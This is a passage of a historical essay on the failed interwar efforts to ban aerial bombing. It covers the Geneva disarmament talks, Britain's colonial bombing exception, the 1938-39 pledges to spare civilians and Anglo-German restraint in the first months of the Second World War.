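On 22 June 1932 President Herbert Hoover tried to get past these arguments with a plan to cut the world's armaments by nearly a third, abolish all bombing aeroplanes and prohibit all bombing from the air. Hugh Gibson, who presented it at Geneva, said that the United States would give up about 300 bombers. Hoover did not explain how to tell a bomber from a scout or an airliner, although the Air Commission had reported two weeks earlier that it could not do so by name.

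Abolition also made the problem of airliners harder, because the fewer bombers the powers kept, the more converted airliners would matter. If two countries have a thousand bombers each, fifty converted airliners make little difference, but if neither has any bombers, the country with fifty large airliners has the only bomber force.

Britain answered on 7 July that it would "go to any length" with the other powers to save civilians from bombing, but its proposals were more cautious. It suggested banning bombing "save within limits" that a convention would define, capping the weight of military aircraft, with exceptions for troop-carriers and flying boats, and restricting total numbers. It added that it relied more than any other power on aircraft to police undeveloped regions.

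The General Commission put these ideas together in a resolution of 23 July 1932. The resolution contained two measures on bombing:

1. "Air attack against the civilian population shall be absolutely prohibited."
2. The parties would agree "as between themselves" to abolish all bombing from the air, provided that they could also agree on ways of making the ban effective. These were to include limits on the number and characteristics of military aircraft, public regulation of civil aviation, and an international regime for the larger civil aircraft.

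Germany and the Soviet Union voted against the resolution. It was not binding, because its measures were to form part of a convention that the conference had not yet written.

The Bureau, the conference's steering committee, asked the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga how to proceed. De Madariaga (1932) argued in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* that the ban on attacking civilians would remain "purely theoretical" unless governments also confined bombing to military objectives or abolished it. A promise not to attack civilians leaves open whether a government may bomb a railway yard surrounded by houses. If it may, its airmen can kill the people in the houses and truthfully report that they were attacking the yard. Confining bombing to military objectives would specify what airmen could aim at, as the jurists had tried to do in 1923, but the dispute over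 the houses would remain. Abolishing bombing would end that dispute by making every raid unlawful.

De Madariaga therefore advised the Bureau to deal with abolition first. He thought a drafting committee could then easily write the rule about civilians. His reasoning was sound, but following it would delay the simplest measure, a ban on attacking civilians, until the Bureau had settled the hardest, the abolition of bombing. Abolition in turn would have to wait for an agreement on airliners.

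### The French plan for civil aviation

In the first week of the conference, France had proposed a plan for dealing with airliners. It wanted to sort all aircraft by unladen weight and decide who could own each class. The plan left the weights blank for the experts to fill in.

| Class of aircraft | Permitted owners |
|---|---|
| Small civil aircraft | anyone |
| Large civil aircraft | an international air transport service under the League |
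| Light military aircraft | any national air force |
| Medium military aircraft | the air forces of states that promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor |
| Heavy military aircraft | an international air force under the League |

The French delegation worked out the civil part in April 1932, in a paper the League issued as *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). It started from the premise that arming a civil aircraft made it a military one. Limiting the size of airliners would reduce this danger but also hold back a useful form of transport. If no nation owned the large airliners, they could keep getting larger without adding to any nation's military strength.

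Under the scheme, each state would have forbidden its citizens to build, own or fly civil aircraft that exceeded the ceiling, except on behalf of the international service. It would buy its airlines' existing large machines and hand them over to an International Air Transport Union, which would credit their value against the state's entrance fee. All European countries would belong to one union, and other continents could join it or form their own.

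Every member state would have a seat in the union's assembly, which would decide on the routes. The union would license international companies to fly them. These companies would recruit their pilots from the member states in fair proportions, and the union would divide orders for new aircraft among the members' factories. A government could have an unprofitable service to one of its colonies if it covered the losses, but it could not own the aircraft.

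The League would supervise the unions and could requisition any of their aircraft at any time. The member states would promise never to requisition or capture the aircraft themselves, and to help the League when it requisitioned them. If one country attacked another, the League could use the airliners against the aggressor, together with its own heavy bombers and the medium bombers on loan from the national air forces.

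The plan was most vulnerable if a government decided to break its promise. States would still own the airfields, and the memorandum allowed the companies to employ local people as ground staff. On any given night, a would-be aggressor's own citizens would be looking after a number of large airliners on its airfields, and it could seize them before morning. But it would get only the aircraft that happened to be there, it would need bomb racks and trained crews for them, and its neighbours would notice as soon as the morning services failed to arrive. The League would still have the rest of the fleet. The plan would therefore have made conversion small in scale and conspicuous, though not impossible.

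The weight ceiling left another gap, since by the Air Commission's own estimates a small private aeroplane below it could do harm if it had enough range and carried gas or incendiaries over a city. The French delegation conceded that a weight limit might not be enough and that engine power might have to be limited too. A very low ceiling would have closed more of the gap, but it would have put nearly all of civil aviation under international control.

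The plan also needed a League that could act quickly. France said its proposals would be "ineffective and even unthinkable" without compulsory arbitration of disputes, an agreed definition of an aggressor, rapid decisions by whoever commanded the international force, and inspection of armaments. This was a great deal to ask in February 1932, because Japan had invaded Manchuria the previous September and the League had failed to stop it. Nothing in the French plan would take effect until every party had ratified the convention, so a single government could block it.

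The Americans objected for a different reason. When the General Commission discussed abolishing military aviation and controlling civil aviation in February 1933, Gibson said that the geographical position of the United States made such control neither feasible nor desirable there, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). American airlines mostly flew between American cities, which no hostile bomber could reach, and the United States did not belong to the League, which was to supervise the scheme. Anthony Eden, a junior British minister, told the same meeting that unregulated air development would end in tragedy.

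Gibson's objection should not have ended the plan. The French memorandum already allowed for separate unions on different continents, and the July resolution made an exception for regions where an international regime was unsuitable. The European countries, whose cities lay within an hour or two of each other's airfields, could have gone ahead without the Americans. Many seem to have been willing. According to a letter in The Spectator, more than half the delegations on the Air Commission said in 1933 that they would accept a sound plan of internationalisation to make complete air disarmament possible. The writer, who was campaigning for such a plan, named France, Spain, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and Turkey. The list does not include Germany, whose airliners worried France most.

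### The British draft of March 1933

Britain tried to rescue the conference on 16 March 1933 with a complete draft treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). Article 34 abolished bombing from the air, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The draft left the problem of civil aviation to a future Permanent Disarmament Commission, which was to work out how to abolish military aircraft altogether if it could find an effective way of supervising civil ones. Otherwise, it was to work out the smallest number of military aircraft that each country needed. A second disarmament conference would then consider the results.

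In the meantime each power would reduce its air force to a fixed number of aeroplanes, plus up to a quarter as many in immediate reserve. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States would have 500 each, Poland and Czechoslovakia 200 each, and Belgium 150. Eden said these limits would halve the air forces concerned.

The draft limited military aeroplanes to three tons unladen and required the parties to destroy heavier ones in stages. This would have eliminated the large night bombers but not light bombers such as the Hawker Hart, a standard British type that weighed a little over one ton. The draft again exempted troop-carriers and flying boats, provided that governments reported them every year. Britain knew from experience that troop-carriers could serve as bombers. In Iraq in the early 1920s, squadron commander Arthur Harris, who later directed the British bombing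 of Germany, had fitted bomb racks to his Vickers Vernon transports and used them as heavy bombers.

### Air control and the police exception

The "police purposes" in Article 34 referred to air control, the policing of colonial territory by bombing or the threat of it. Britain adopted it on a large scale in Iraq, which it governed under a League mandate. A rebellion there in 1920 had tied down a large army and cost tens of millions of pounds. Britain expected aircraft to do the same work for far less, and in October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command of all British forces in the country. Britain also used the method in Aden and on the north-west frontier of India. France, Spain and Italy bombed rebels in their own colonies.

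In a typical case, a tribe raided its neighbours or refused to pay taxes, and officials ordered its leaders to submit by a set date. If they did not, aircraft dropped leaflets warning people to leave their villages. Aircraft then bombed houses, crops and animals, sometimes day after day, until the tribe gave in. In a war between states, the rules of 1923 would have forbidden most of this, because it was meant to pressure a population by destroying its property.

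The General Commission debated Article 34 on 27 May 1933. The British exception drew strong objections, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933). Some delegates asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy this fruit of civilisation when people closer to the capital could not. The Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, condemned bombing in general and spoke of what his country had suffered from foreign raids. Japanese aircraft had bombed a crowded district of Shanghai days before the conference opened. The American delegate, Hugh Wilson, argued that a ban had to be "absolute, unqualified and universal". He said that people were coming to regard bombing as a crime and that any exception would weaken that conviction.

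Eden defended the exception on humanitarian grounds. He argued that if Britain could not bomb unruly tribes, it would have to send troops against them, and more people would be killed. He said that warning the tribes was usually enough by itself. He offered to specify the regions where the exception would apply. He also doubted that Iraq, which had become independent the year before, would give up bombing either.

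The comparison with a ground campaign is partly fair, since punitive expeditions also burned villages and killed people. But a government that can punish a tribe from the air, without risking many of its own soldiers, may do so more often and for smaller offences. A warning also does little to help people whose food and shelter the aircraft are about to destroy.

The more serious objection for disarmament was that a country that reserved the right to bomb tribesmen had to keep bombers, bombs and trained crews, which it could move elsewhere. A squadron of Harts stationed on the Indian frontier could fly home in stages and bomb a European city. The exception applied to the use of bombers, but it also defeated the accompanying limit on keeping them.

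Britain might have avoided the row with different wording. The July resolution had abolished bombing only "as between" the parties, which left out colonial targets such as the tribes in Aden. Britain instead announced the complete abolition of bombing and then made an exception for itself, which drew attention to colonial bombing that several other empires were also carrying out.

Article 34 still passed its first reading. Lord Londonderry, the air minister at the time, told the House of Lords in 1935 that he had struggled to preserve the bomber even for use on the imperial frontiers. Critics of the government quoted the remark for years as proof that Britain had wrecked the talks.

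### Germany leaves

In December 1932 Britain, France and Italy, with American support, accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights within a system that gave security to all. Adolf Hitler became chancellor the following month. The British draft did not extend this equality to aircraft. Countries not listed in its table, including Germany, were to stay as they had been on 1 January 1933, which for Germany meant having no military aeroplanes. France, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Belgium together would have had 1,050.

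In the May debate the German delegate, Rudolf Nadolny, said that Germany would do everything possible to prevent the military use of civil aircraft. This offer is hard to take at face value, since Hermann Göring's new air ministry was already preparing a secret air force. Civil trade gave it some cover. The American magazine Time reported in 1934 that Britain had recently sold Germany eighty aero engines, and mentioned rumours of a German attempt to buy 150 more "for commercial purposes". Germany's first bomber squadrons flew an adapted airliner, the Junkers Ju 52.

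Germany left the conference on 14 October 1933 and simultaneously announced its withdrawal from the League. Henderson kept the conference open while the main powers negotiated privately. In a letter of January 1934, printed in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents, Volume III* (1936), he recalled that the powers had been too far apart on several political questions for a general debate to achieve anything. The General Commission met for the last time in June 1934.

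The air talks were in trouble well before Germany's departure caused the conference to fail. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1936), the Air Commission last met on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain presented its draft and seven months before Germany left. By then the delegates had failed to define a bomber and had referred the question of civil aviation to a body that did not yet exist.

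Convertibility was a real difficulty, as the Ju 52 showed, but probably not an insoluble one, since France had produced a workable scheme and many European governments were ready to consider it. But those governments did not trust the League, which would have had to own bombers, requisition airliners and identify an aggressor within days. France would not give up its superiority without that protection, and Germany would not accept permanent inferiority. This quarrel probably did more damage than any technical problem, because even a perfect definition of a bomber would not have settled how many each country should have.

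The police exception mattered less than its critics believed. If Britain had given it up in May 1933, abolishing military aircraft would still have depended on supervising airliners, and Germany would still have been left out of the table. The exception did make Britain a poor advocate for abolition. The American objection mattered even less, because a European agreement did not need to include American airlines.

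British ministers saw no point in trying again. In June 1935 Eden told an MP who wanted to resume the air talks that doing so would serve no useful purpose until the powers had reached an understanding (Hansard, 1935). A month later Sir Samuel Hoare, by then foreign secretary, said it would be difficult to call a conference that one of the chief participants would not attend (Hansard). Germany had announced that March that it had an air force, and Britain and France were building bombers of their own.

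The ban on attacking civilians was the only part of the July resolution that governments could still adopt without counting aeroplanes or agreeing on who should own airliners. They needed only to declare that they would observe it, although this would leave open de Madariaga's question of what counted as an attack on civilians.

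## The pledges of 1938 and 1939 to spare civilians

In 1938 and 1939 governments took up this simpler ban, though not in a treaty. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, stated three principles in Parliament, and the League Assembly adopted them almost word for word. When Germany invaded Poland, the main European powers publicly promised to spare civilians from bombing. Each promise bound a government only while its opponents showed the same restraint.

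### Ethiopia, Spain and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and bombed towns from the first day. Its aircraft also dropped mustard gas, although Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas in war. In December they bombed a Swedish Red Cross hospital at Malka Dida and dropped leaflets calling the raid a punishment for the killing of a captured Italian airman. Ethiopia protested to the League, which had already imposed economic sanctions over the invasion. The sanctions did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, two months after Italy annexed Ethiopia.

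In the Spanish civil war, General Franco's rebels depended heavily on German and Italian aircraft. On 26 April 1937 these aircraft destroyed most of the Basque town of Guernica. The Basque government counted more than 1,600 dead, while many later estimates range from 150 to 300. Franco's headquarters denied that any raid had happened and said that retreating Basques had burned the town. German officers later claimed they had been aiming at a bridge.

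Franco's side was less evasive about Barcelona, which its aircraft bombed for three days in March 1938. The Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker said the attackers had announced that they would bomb the population every three hours until it surrendered (Airminded, *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — I*, 2011). In the same debate, Arthur Henderson, a Labour MP and son of the president of the disarmament conference, cited more than 1,000 casualties in Barcelona, 378 dead in Alicante and 500 casualties in the small town of Granollers, where the British minister had reported that there were no military objectives (Airminded, *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III*, 2011).

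Japan began a full-scale invasion of China in July 1937. That September a League committee, and then the whole Assembly, condemned the Japanese bombing of open Chinese towns. In a message to the Assembly, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, said that his government had repeatedly objected to such bombing in notes to Japan. The raids continued. Henderson told the Commons that Japanese aircraft had attacked Canton twelve times in the fortnight to 11 June 1938, killing an estimated 3,000 civilians and wounding 5,500. A Japanese spokesman told the press that month that the bombing was meant to show the Chinese that resistance was futile.

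Britain's own record of air control also weakened its protests. According to a report in Papers Past, Henderson asked Chamberlain whether spokesmen for Japan and Franco were citing British "police bombing" to counter the protests, and Chamberlain agreed that they were.

Protest led to one useful inquiry. In 1938 Britain sent a team of officers to Spain to investigate raids on civilian areas in government territory. According to a cable in Papers Past, the League Council concluded from their reports in January 1939 that some attacks had hit civilians intentionally or through negligence, and it condemned those attacks. The team showed that outsiders could establish the facts of a raid, but its findings did not help the Spanish government, and Franco's troops entered Barcelona six days after the Council's resolution.

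Threats of force had worked better at sea. Under the Nyon agreement of September 1937, British and French warships patrolled the Mediterranean with orders to attack submarines that preyed on merchant ships, and sinkings on the high seas fell sharply. The governments soon extended the agreement to aircraft, but Franco's aircraft went on attacking British ships inside Spanish ports, where the patrols did not operate. Noel-Baker counted ten ships sunk in a year and wanted the navy to fire on the attackers. According to Hansard, Chamberlain replied that this would mean intervening in the war in Spain and might start a general European one, but that he would continue to protest and claim compensation.

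### Chamberlain's three principles

The House of Commons had voted unanimously in February 1938 for an international agreement against bombing civilians. At the end of May the government was still studying the "technical and legal difficulties", as a cable from Rugby in Papers Past put it. In the debate of 21 June, Chamberlain said that there was no generally accepted code for air warfare, but that three principles of the law of land and sea war applied to it:

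1. Deliberate attacks on civilian populations are unlawful.
2. Airmen must aim at legitimate military objectives, and must be able to identify them.
3. They must take reasonable care not to bomb civilians in the neighbourhood.

He then explained how hard it would be to apply them. He asked whether a church became a military objective if a division used it as its headquarters. An air force that had killed civilians could always reply that it had been aiming at something else. A fast bomber released its bombs miles before the target, so it was hard to tell whether a miss was due to carelessness or ordinary error.

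Chamberlain was describing the law, not announcing what Britain would do in a war. One later history treats the speech as a British promise to bomb only purely military targets. The historian Brett Holman, who writes Airminded, points out that Chamberlain did not literally promise this, although the speech amounted to much the same thing in practice.

In September 1938 a junior British minister, Euan Wallace, presented the principles to the League Assembly in Geneva. The Assembly adopted them on 30 September, the day of the Munich agreement, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia. Forty-nine states attended, but Germany, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft had done most of the bombing, had all announced their withdrawal from the League.

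Spain and China, the two states under attack, did not expect much. The Spanish delegate, Pablo de Azcárate, admitted that nothing the League did could now help Spain in time, according to the New Zealand delegation's report in the National Library of New Zealand. He said his government still refused to take reprisals against civilians on Franco's side. Wellington Koo, for China, asked for a convention against bombing and an embargo on aviation supplies to the countries responsible. The Assembly only recommended that the League's Council publish the findings of the British team in Spain and collect evidence on other cases. Poland and Hungary abstained even on this. The Polish delegate was ready to accept general rules but would not pass judgement on any particular situation, according to the same report.

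The 1938 texts were much shorter than the rules of 1923, and they differed from them in substance too.

| | Rules of 1923 | Chamberlain, June 1938 | League, September 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians | no bombing to terrorise or injure them | no "deliberate attacks" on them | no "intentional bombing" of them |
| Permitted targets | listed kinds of object offering a distinct military advantage | "legitimate military objectives" that airmen can identify | the same |
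| Civilians near a target | away from the front, no attack that requires "indiscriminate bombardment" | "reasonable care" | no bombing of them "through negligence" |
| Towns near the front | open to bombing if enough troops are probably there | no special rule | no special rule |

The new wording was stricter in two respects. It dropped the special permission to bomb towns near the front, and it required airmen to identify their target, which would rule out dropping bombs through cloud on a district known to contain a factory. But it also dropped the list of targets, so an officer who wanted to call workers' houses a military objective no longer had to explain why they were not on it.

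The provisions on nearby civilians are harder to compare. Article 24 at least arguably barred the squadron from attacking the engine works at night, since most of the bombs would fall on the surrounding streets. Under the principles of 1938, its commander could argue that the crews had aimed as carefully as anyone could in the dark, so the misses were not negligent. His critics could reply that sending the crews at all, knowing the odds, was negligent. The British government took the stricter view in the orders it gave its own forces a year later, which the British Embassy in Washington summarised as requiring a reasonable expectation that damage would be confined to the target.

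The Assembly called the principles "a necessary basis for any subsequent regulations", but nobody wrote those regulations. In *The Bombing of Civilians*, The Spectator (1938) doubted that any country would think a single gas mask unnecessary even if every nation ratified the proposals. In March 1939 an MP asked when the resolution would take effect, and R. A. Butler, the junior foreign minister, answered that practical steps were under consideration (Hansard). On 1 August another MP wanted a direct appeal to Germany, and Butler again referred to the principles, according to a cable in Papers Past.

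### Roosevelt's appeal

Germany attacked Poland on 1 September 1939. The same day, President Franklin D. Roosevelt (1939) sent identical messages to London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw.

He addressed "every government which may be engaged in hostilities", but he sent the message only to these five, and it made no commitment on behalf of the United States. It did not go to Moscow, although Soviet troops entered Poland on 17 September, or to Tokyo, although Japan was still bombing Chinese cities.

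Roosevelt asked each government "publicly to affirm its determination" to refrain from bombing civilians. He requested an immediate reply, which governments could give within hours because they did not have to sign or ratify anything.

The appeal asked governments to renounce the bombing from the air of "civilian populations or of unfortified cities". It did not mention artillery. The word "unfortified" brought back the old test of whether a place was defended, which the jurists at The Hague had rejected for aircraft sixteen years earlier.

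Armed forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians, but only "upon the understanding" that all their opponents scrupulously observed the same rules. This condition took back much of the promise, since an enemy raid on civilians was a circumstance in which it would lapse. Because the condition covered "all" opponents, a government fighting three enemies could consider itself free if one of them broke the rules, much as the entry into a war of a single state outside the agreement had released every party to the balloon declarations.

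### The replies

| Reply | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1 September | to refrain from such attacks and bomb only "strictly military objectives" | all opponents scrupulously observe the same rules |
| France, 1 September | to spare civilians as far as possible and bomb only "strictly military objectives" | France may take any action it thinks appropriate if the enemy does not observe the same limits |
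| Germany, 1 September | to bomb only military objectives | opposing air forces keep to the same rule |
| Britain and France together, 3 September | to attack only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word", from the air, from the sea or with artillery | both may take any action they think appropriate if the enemy fails to observe any of their restrictions |

The British Embassy in Washington delivered the first British reply, and Bullitt (1939), the American ambassador in Paris, cabled the French one. President Ignacy Mościcki replied for Poland. Later that month, in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt (1939) described the belligerents' replies as promises to limit their air forces to military objectives.

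Hitler replied that he endorsed the appeal "unconditionally", but two sentences later he made the enemy's restraint a "self-evident prerequisite". He had been blunter in his speech to the Reichstag that day. According to the French ambassador's account, reproduced in ibiblio's *The Outbreak of Hostilities*, he said the war would spare women and children, but an enemy who took this as a licence would get an answer that deprived him of sight and hearing.

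The British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, was unsure what Germany had promised. On 13 September he told the House of Lords that, as far as he knew, Germany's reply to Roosevelt covered only gas. The next day, as Hansard records, he corrected himself and read out Hitler's message, which had been public for some time.

The joint declaration of 3 September was the most detailed of the promises. It added rules on submarines, merchant shipping, gas and cultural monuments. In its final paragraph, Britain and France reserved the freedom to abandon all of its promises if the enemy broke "any of the restrictions". By 13 September, Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, was complaining in the Lords that German submarines were leaving crews in open boats far from land (Hansard). Read literally, the declaration allowed Britain to respond by bombing German cities.

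Britain publicly threatened to respond to a breach as it saw fit, but its orders to commanders were much more restrictive. According to the confidential summary that the British Embassy in Washington gave the Americans on 12 September, the orders limited bombing to the armed forces, their bases and stores, and military transport. They excluded factories, although the 1923 rules would have allowed attacks on important arms works. The summary acknowledged that the orders were stricter than international law required. Commanders were not to relax them without further instructions, "even in retaliation" for indiscriminate German bombing.

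### How a conditional pledge works

A conditional pledge depends on the opponent's ability to retaliate in kind. If two governments both prefer no bombing of cities to bombing by both sides, each has a reason to hold back, as long as it expects the other to do the same and believes that its own first raid would end the arrangement.

Lord Mottistone, a former war minister, wanted Britain to go further and promise never to break its pledge, even if doing so would ensure victory. He feared that bombing one small factory in a small town would lead by stages to the destruction of capitals. Strabolgi objected that an absolute promise would free Germany from committing men and materials to air raid precautions. This was a good argument for keeping the pledge conditional, because an enemy that knew Britain would not retaliate would have nothing to lose by bombing first.

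But a threat of this kind can protect civilians only if both sides know what would trigger it, and the pledges of 1939 were vague about that. It was unclear whether a city with anti-aircraft guns counted as "fortified", and whether a ban on bombing "civilian populations" covered only raids aimed at them or any raid likely to kill them. Strabolgi could think of only one target in Germany, the island fortress of Heligoland, that Britain could bomb without risk to civilians. So on the wider reading Britain had promised to bomb almost nothing in Germany, but on the narrower one it could bomb a barracks in the middle of Berlin.

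The replies replaced Roosevelt's two phrases with "military objectives", but none defined the term. Britain had a rough definition in its secret list, which it asked the Americans not to publicise. The French had issued similar orders, and Britain understood that Poland had agreed to do the same, according to the covering letter from the British Embassy in Washington. Secrecy made sense because a published list would have told the Germans which of their factories were safe. But without such a list from their enemies, the Germans could not tell whether a bomb had gone astray or British policy had changed.

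There was also no one to settle such a question. On 27 September the Liberal MP Geoffrey Mander proposed that a neutral commission visit the site of any alleged bombing of civilians and report whether it was deliberate. The belligerents would promise to take no reprisals until it had reported, and none at all if the deaths were accidental. Former President Hoover had suggested something similar. According to Hansard, Butler replied that the difficulties would be "almost insuperable" and cited past experience of such commissions. A year earlier, the League had congratulated Britain on its investigators in Spain.

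Some of the difficulties were real. The commission would have needed quick access to places under attack, and it could have examined craters but not the attackers' orders. It would have been useless against a government that had decided to bomb civilians. It could have helped most when both sides wanted to keep the pledge but an accident or false report made one suspect the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each week there is a 5 per cent chance that such an incident convinces one side that the other has cheated. The chance that the pledge survives for 26 weeks is then 0.95²⁶, or about 26 per cent. If a trusted commission could clear up four out of five such incidents, the weekly risk would fall to 1 per cent and the chance of survival would be 0.99²⁶, or about 77 per cent. Small risks of misunderstanding can therefore add up quickly when each side has to judge the other's conduct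 by itself.

A government could also use the condition to get out of its promise. On 13 September Hitler's headquarters issued a communiqué on Poland, which Kirk (1939), the American chargé d'affaires in Berlin, cabled to Washington. Headquarters accused the Polish authorities of urging civilians to fight inside open towns, and so of turning those towns into war zones. It said German aircraft and artillery would therefore stop showing "excessive consideration" and would teach such places the futility of resistance, the same aim that the Japanese spokesman had given for bombing China. Hitler's reply to Roosevelt had made German restraint depend on how enemy air forces behaved. The communiqué contained no accusation against the Polish air force, so Germany was relying on a new condition, the conduct of the Polish authorities, to justify ending its restraint.

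Poland's foreign minister said that Germany had been methodically bombing open towns from the start. Biddle (1939), the American ambassador to Poland, reported that he and his staff had seen attacks he could hardly explain except as terror. *News of the Week* in The Spectator (1939) called the communiqué Germany's delayed but definitive answer to Roosevelt. Roosevelt could only say that he was shocked and ask the belligerents to renew their orders.

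The pledges also set no limit on what a government could do once it was released from them. In theory, a reprisal should stop when the enemy's breach stops, but the Anglo-French declaration contained no such restriction. Chamberlain added a small limit on 14 September, when he told the Commons that Britain would never attack women and children "for purposes of mere terrorism", whatever others did (Hansard). This part of the promise was unconditional, but "mere" left room for raids that frightened civilians and also served some military purpose. In the same answer he said that the most effective prosecution of the war was the only consideration that must govern British strategy.

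Strabolgi asked whether the German pledge covered Poland as well as the west, and Halifax saw nothing in the wording that limited it to the west. By the middle of September, Britain could therefore have claimed that Germany's actions in Poland had released it from its own pledge. It chose not to, and British aircraft continued to drop leaflets over Germany.

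## Restraint between Britain and Germany, September 1939 to May 1940

For the first eight months of the war, Britain and Germany attacked each other's warships from the air but did not bomb each other's cities. In Poland, German aircraft bombed towns from the first morning, although Hitler's promise to Roosevelt also covered Poland. This suggests that the promises alone do not explain the restraint in the west.

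### The orders on each side

On 1 September 1939 the British Cabinet approved two alternative programmes for Bomber Command, the long-range bomber force of the Royal Air Force (RAF). If Germany began unrestricted bombing, the command would attack oil plants and other vital targets, even if civilians suffered. If Germany kept to military targets, the command would attack the German fleet and drop leaflets, according to *La Drôle de Guerre*, a chapter of an official history of the RAF.

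The secret instructions to commanders covered only the milder programme and excluded factories. They allowed attacks on fuel stored in a military base or in open fields, but not on other bulk stocks. Commanders could not bomb anti-aircraft guns in the middle of a town, because the damage would probably spread beyond the guns. The instructions also called it "clearly illegal" to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target that crews knew was there but could not locate, though Bomber Command was doing much the same within two years.

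The British government described the list of targets to Washington as a policy it might be "expedient to adopt at the outset of the war". The Cabinet alone would decide whether to retaliate.

In his first war directive, dated 31 August, Hitler also reserved the right to decide on any attack on London, according to WW2DB's *Führer Directive 1*. In the translation on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he told the Luftwaffe, the German air force, to prepare to disrupt British imports, arms production and troop transports, and to take any good opportunity to attack massed warships. But he did not want the British mainland attacked by forces too small to achieve more than a partial success, because that would waste the first blow. This part of the directive did not mention civilians.

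### Raids on warships

Britain attacked first, sending 29 bombers on 4 September against German warships at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel. The bombs that hit the *Admiral Scheer* failed to explode, probably because they had delayed fuses and bounced off its armoured deck. Seven aircraft did not return. Bomber Command then avoided the naval bases until November, when the War Cabinet, under pressure from Winston Churchill at the Admiralty, authorised attacks near them again. Crews were still not allowed to bomb a ship in dock or alongside a quay, where a miss might kill civilians.

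| Date (1939) | Force and area | Aircraft lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 29 Blenheims and Wellingtons, Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel | 7 | slight damage to two ships |
| 29 September | 11 Hampdens, near Heligoland | 5 | attacked two destroyers |
| 3 December | 24 Wellingtons, Heligoland | 0 | sank a minesweeper |
| 14 December | 12 Wellingtons, approaches to Wilhelmshaven | 6 | cloud too low for their bombs |
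| 18 December | 22 Wellingtons, Wilhelmshaven | 12 | no attack, because every ship was in dock or harbour |

The raid of 3 December killed nobody, and a German report praised the crews for avoiding the houses on Heligoland. The raid also encouraged the belief that Wellingtons in tight formation could defend themselves. On 18 December German radar picked up the formation in a clear sky, and fighters attacked from the side and above, where the Wellingtons' gun turrets could not reach them. The bombers caught fire easily because their fuel tanks were not self-sealing. The survivors had flown over many warships without attacking them.

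Until spring 1940, Bomber Command flew 861 sorties against German shipping, dropped 61 tons of bombs (about 70 kg per sortie) and lost 41 bombers. In daylight, bombers often failed to reach their targets, contrary to Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through. After 18 December 1939 the command stopped sending Wellingtons and Hampdens to the German coast by day, and in the campaigns of April and May it used them at night.

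The switch to night flying made the instructions much harder to follow, because crews could seldom be sure of identifying their targets or confining the damage to them. The problem was not yet urgent, because most aircraft flying over Germany at night carried only leaflets.

German crews worked under similar limits. On 16 October they attacked British cruisers in the Firth of Forth but spared a large warship that had just entered the dock at Rosyth, because they had orders not to endanger civilians. On 16 March 1940 German aircraft raided the fleet anchorage at Scapa Flow, and a stray bomb killed a man in a nearby Orkney village, the first British civilian to die in an air raid on land during the war. Three nights later, British bombers attacked a German seaplane base with no civilian housing nearby, at Hörnum on the island of Sylt. Neither government escalated the exchange.

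### Leaflets

On Britain's first night at war, ten Whitley bombers dropped leaflets over Hamburg, Bremen and the Ruhr, telling the Germans that their leaders had drawn them into an unnecessary war. About a week later the War Cabinet suspended the flights because critics were remarking that Britain was sending Germany Chamberlain's latest broadcast while Poland burned. It allowed them again before the end of the month, mainly to train crews and observe German defences. Officials publicly called them only "special reconnaissance".

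The flights were dangerous even though the Germans seldom interfered. On the night of 27 October, four Whitleys dropped leaflets over southern Germany in severe icing, and only two got back to their airfield. By April the RAF had lost aircraft on 6 per cent of its leaflet sorties, a higher rate than in its operations against shipping. The Air Ministry pulped leaflets it disapproved of. It worried that a leaflet that violated international law might provoke German reprisals against captured crews.

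### The bombing of Poland

At 4.40 a.m. on 1 September, German dive-bombers attacked Wieluń, a small Polish town near the border. *Airpower in 20th Century*, a collection on air doctrine, says the town had no military targets or industry, and that the raid killed 1,200 people and destroyed 70 per cent of the town. Other estimates of the deaths are much lower, and some historians think the airmen expected to find Polish troops there. Hitler endorsed Roosevelt's appeal later the same day.

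Witnesses disagreed about when Germany began to bomb civilians systematically. According to the Press Association's *Aerial Terror*, the Polish foreign minister said it did so from the outset, but Biddle, the American ambassador, told *The Times* after his escape that German aircraft had at first concentrated on airfields, aircraft factories and military camps, and had set out to terrorise civilians only in the later stages.

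The heaviest raid came on 25 September, when about 400 aircraft bombed Warsaw, which was surrounded and still resisting. The city surrendered two days later. According to *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the American research organisation RAND, Hitler's generals had earlier talked him out of such an attack because it would waste aircraft without helping their operations. They presumably dropped this objection once they had to take the city by force.

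Germany had a better legal case for bombing Warsaw than for bombing Wieluń. Warsaw had a large garrison and German troops were at its edge, so it was a defended town under the old test. The 1923 rules would also have allowed bombing there, if the commander weighed the danger to civilians. Neither test would excuse the attack on Wieluń unless the Germans had good reason to think Polish troops were in the town.

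On 18 September, Roosevelt asked the belligerents to renew their orders. He was responding to a telegram from the Polish president, who had reported thousands of dead and wounded in places of no great military importance. Only Germany was accused, but Roosevelt addressed all the belligerents and attached no threat or deadline. The request changed nothing for Britain and France, whose orders were still in force.

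Two days later a British minister, Sir Edward Grigg, told the Commons that Britain's ambassador had confirmed Biddle's account, including the bombing of an undefended village where the foreign embassies had taken refuge. Hansard (1939) records that Arthur Henderson then asked whether the government was in touch with Roosevelt about this, and that Grigg told him to ask another department.

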